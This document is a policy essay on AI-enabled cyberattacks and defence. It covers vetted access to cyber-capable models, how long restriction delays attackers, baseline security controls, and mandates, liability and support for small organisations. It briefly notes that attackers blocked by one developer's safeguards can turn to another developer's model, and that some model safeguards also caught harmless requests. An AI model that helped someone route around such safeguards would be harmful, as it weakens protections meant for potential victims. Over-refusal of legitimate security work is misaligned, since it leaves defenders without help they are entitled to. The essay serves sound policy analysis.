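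OpenAI's levels differ mainly in which requests the model accepts. The company did not intend the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. It expects to widen access as it gets better at checking who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the owner has authorised the work. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic still had two versions of one model in November, and organisations could apply for the less restricted one.

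Vetted access is partly a way of strengthening defences. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company extended Project Glasswing, its scheme for finding and fixing flaws early, to about 150 new organisations. OpenAI requires users of its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing, so some security specialists have to adopt a baseline control before they get access.

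Restricting models also hinders defenders. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average, and sometimes caught harmless requests. That average could be low even if the safeguards placed a heavy burden on security staff. If 2 per cent of sessions involved security work, and the safeguards triggered in all of those and in 2 per cent of the rest, they would interrupt every defender but trigger in only about 4 per cent of sessions overall.

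Vetted defenders can lose access too. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time because of US export controls, and Anthropic restored it to some American organisations once the government approved. Small organisations may never have access. A school without security staff, for example, is unlikely to apply and would struggle to act on what the model found.

### How much time does restriction buy?

OpenAI had a rival to Mythos Preview within about a month. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the rival, GPT-5.5, was nearly as good at finding and exploiting flaws. This did not immediately give criminals the same ability, because OpenAI also had safeguards. Restricting a model delays criminals only until a comparable one becomes available with weak safeguards or none.

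That could happen if a developer releases an open-weight model of similar ability, or if attackers find a hosted one that is easier to misuse. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards differ widely between developers. An attacker whom one company blocks can therefore try another. The blog Educated Guesswork concludes that sophisticated users can't be kept from misusing models and that policy should focus on the damage misuse causes.

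If open-weight models trail the best restricted ones by four to six months, a software maker that issued a patch early in that period could protect many of its customers before attackers caught up, because the median organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to remove a flaw completely. This depends largely on how fast makers can confirm and repair the flaws that AI finds, which has been a bottleneck.

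The same delay would do little to increase coverage. Among the smallest British businesses, the share requiring two-factor authentication rose by eight percentage points in the latest year. At that pace, four to six months would add about three or four points. Holding back a model to give ordinary firms time to prepare would therefore probably achieve little unless someone also sped up their preparation.

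But "a few months" can understate the value of restriction, because attackers stay several months behind for as long as developers keep restricting each new model. If the rate of harm from AI-aided attacks would double every year with the best models freely available, a lag of four to six months would keep that rate 21 to 29 per cent lower at any given time. The reduction would be smaller if attackers didn't use the best models even when they could, and most users of the Artex attack framework chose cheap ones.

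### Does good security make a model safe to release?

A developer can rely on baseline controls to keep the added risk of releasing a model low only if those controls would stop the attacks the model could assist and most targets have them in place. The developer can't ensure that either condition is met.

The earlier worked example shows how much both restrictions and defences matter. In it, each attempted break-in at one of 1,000 organisations has a 1 per cent chance of success if the organisation has the controls and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. Suppose a model release raises the number of attempts on each organisation from one to five a year.

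| Situation | Extra organisations breached per year |
|---|---|
| 60% coverage, controls hold | 147 |
| Full coverage, controls hold | 39 |
| Full coverage, but the chance of success rises from 1% to 5% | 216 |

In the first row, 124 of the 147 extra victims lack some of the basic controls. Investigators could truthfully report that these controls would have prevented most of those breaches, even though the model's release also caused them. In the last row, every organisation has done what the security agencies ask, but the model has made the controls less effective.

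The developer could also reach the same conclusion by arguing that its model adds little to what attackers can already do with free ones. The developer can test this by comparing the models on the same networks. If a free model succeeds nearly as often and as cheaply, a release probably adds little risk, even in a country with poor security.

Withholding a model protects organisations that lack basic security only from attacks that criminals can't carry out without that model. The large number of such organisations therefore isn't enough reason on its own for a developer to withhold its model. It is a good reason to spend money on helping more organisations adopt basic security practices, whatever the developer decides.

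Restricting a model is better justified when it can do something that free models can't, such as break into a hardened network or find flaws in software that many organisations share. Restricting a model that can break into hardened networks mainly protects organisations that already have good security. Badly defended organisations also benefit from restricting a model that can find flaws in shared software, provided that they install the patch while the restriction is still delaying attackers.

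### Why defenders find AI harder to use

Better models help defenders only if they can use them. Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks defenders can't yet use them as freely as attackers can. His post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, opens with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political.

An attack's success is clear at once, because the exploit works or the malicious program contacts its operator. An AI agent can use this signal to correct itself and try again. Defenders often have no such signal, since a quiet network may be safe or may contain a well-hidden intruder.

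A hurried patch can break a live system, and the same risk slows other defensive actions. Martin reports Chismon's observation that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a defensive error that does the same. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw a small example of such an error in their simulated business network, when an AI defender locked itself out.

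Chismon advises organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for human analysts. His post includes a framework for judging automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. For example, disconnecting a receptionist's laptop affects one person and a technician can quickly undo it, but a new rule on the company's main firewall could stop everyone from working.

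The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. According to The Record, the agency reasons that attackers with AI can already do weeks of reconnaissance and searching for flaws in minutes, which could overwhelm traditional defences. But Chismon considers safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem, and tells organisations to keep improving their security by ordinary means instead of waiting for it.

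His argument applies much less to software makers. They can work on a copy of their code, so a mistake harms nobody until it is released. They can also tell fairly clearly whether a patch works, because a good one makes the exploit fail while the program still passes its other tests. Early access to a model lets them patch flaws before attackers have an equally capable one. Each patch can then protect every customer who installs it.

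Defenders also have advantages that do not depend on early access. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists, among others, their ability to shape the network, observe what happens on it and make an attacker get through more than one barrier. It also lists the time an attack takes, but that advantage is shrinking. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra to take over Zero Energy. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces work with the NCSC, AISI expects AI to help defenders harden systems and detect threats.

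The reply to Chismon is persuasive about producing patches, but not about installing them. Each customer has to install a patch on a live system, where an error can stop the business and a person has to take responsibility. AI could therefore make the software that vendors release much safer while many of their customers' machines remain exposed.

### Should the law require particular controls?

One way to raise coverage is to make basic controls compulsory. Woods and Seymour argue against laws that mandate specific controls in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, because the evidence suggests that how an organisation runs a control matters more than whether it has it. UnitedHealth already required MFA across the group when criminals logged in to Change Healthcare through a portal that lacked it. A law with the same requirement would have added a penalty and might have made managers check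 more carefully, but it would not have identified the unprotected portal.

Mandates can also waste effort, because a deadline for patching every vulnerability would mostly cover ones that attackers never use. Woods and Seymour add that a rule covering only severe vulnerabilities would still have been inefficient, because the usual measure of severity was flawed.

Their objection is weaker when a regulator can check the result from outside. A scan can show whether a firewall's management page is open to the internet, so a firm can't comply with a rule against exposing it only on paper. CISA's June directive also avoids some of the waste by giving federal agencies shorter deadlines for riskier flaws. If AI makes more flaws worth exploiting, firms will have fewer they can safely leave unfixed.

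Some evidence suggests that official instructions change behaviour. Israeli firms that fully followed the government's 2017 security directive were more likely to have all six basic controls, though some of them would probably have been more careful even without it.

### Other ways to raise coverage

Governments and large buyers have several alternatives to a general mandate, and the evidence for them is uneven.

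| Measure | Evidence of effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Certification required by buyers | Certified firms make far fewer insurance claims, though they may have been more careful already | A certificate may cover only part of a network |
| Safer defaults | Firms using cloud email make fewer claims than firms running their own servers, but may differ in other ways | Old equipment keeps its old settings |
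| Software liability | Woods and Seymour give none | Cases could take years |
| Lists of exploited flaws | Firms that patch faster make fewer claims, but no study isolates the effect of the lists | Someone still has to install the patch |
| Help for small organisations | Kapoor and Narayanan give none | There are very many of them |

Pressure from buyers may be the fastest way to strengthen defences. The share of large British firms that require suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials more than doubled in a year, and the government requires it for certain contracts. A supplier that would lose a customer without the certificate has a reason to spend more on security than its own expected losses would justify. But this pressure affects only firms that sell to such buyers, so it may not affect a school or a corner shop.

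Safer defaults protect those organisations without any effort on their part. A maker can ship a router with its management page closed, or turn on automatic updates, and every buyer gets the protection. Makers have little reason to do this if customers choose on price and convenience, and a government can't easily steer customers towards safer products. Woods and Seymour think a central authority shouldn't endorse or condemn particular products based on insurance claims, which can't show that a product caused the breaches.

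They suggest that software liability may deal with the problem better. A judge or regulator would set clear rules for when a software maker is liable for releasing an insecure product. That would move some of the cost of a breach from the victims to the company best placed to prevent it, and give makers a financial reason to choose safer defaults. The rules would need to treat volunteers who maintain free software differently, since they have no sales revenue to pay damages with.

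Woods and Seymour are most positive about public information that helps organisations decide what to fix. The US government funds the CVE catalogue of known flaws and a centre that helps makers respond to them, and CISA publishes a list of flaws that attackers have exploited. Woods and Seymour think this support could partly explain why fast patching works so well. CISA's list can't explain all of the effect, because one of the main insurance studies covers claims up to June 2021 and the list began that November. Organisations that use the list must also fix the flaws themselves, and they fully fix only a minority of them.

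They also raise the possibility of a similar public list of dangerous settings, ranked by risk. An early entry would be Remote Desktop, a Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere, on machines reachable from the internet. Such a list would suit the attacks of 2026, many of which exploited exposed pages and poor configuration that no patch would have fixed.

Small organisations need someone to do the security work as well as advise them on it. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and rewards for researchers who find flaws outside the technology industry. They call Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient. Scale is a difficulty, since nearly 1.1 million British businesses do not cover all five Cyber Essentials areas. Spending even £500 on each business would cost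 about £550 million.

It may be cheaper to work through the companies that many small firms already pay to handle some of their security. A government could subsidise overnight monitoring by these companies, or require them to patch customers' exposed systems within a set time. One provider could then protect thousands of firms that will never hire a security specialist, though an attacker who broke into the provider might reach all of them.
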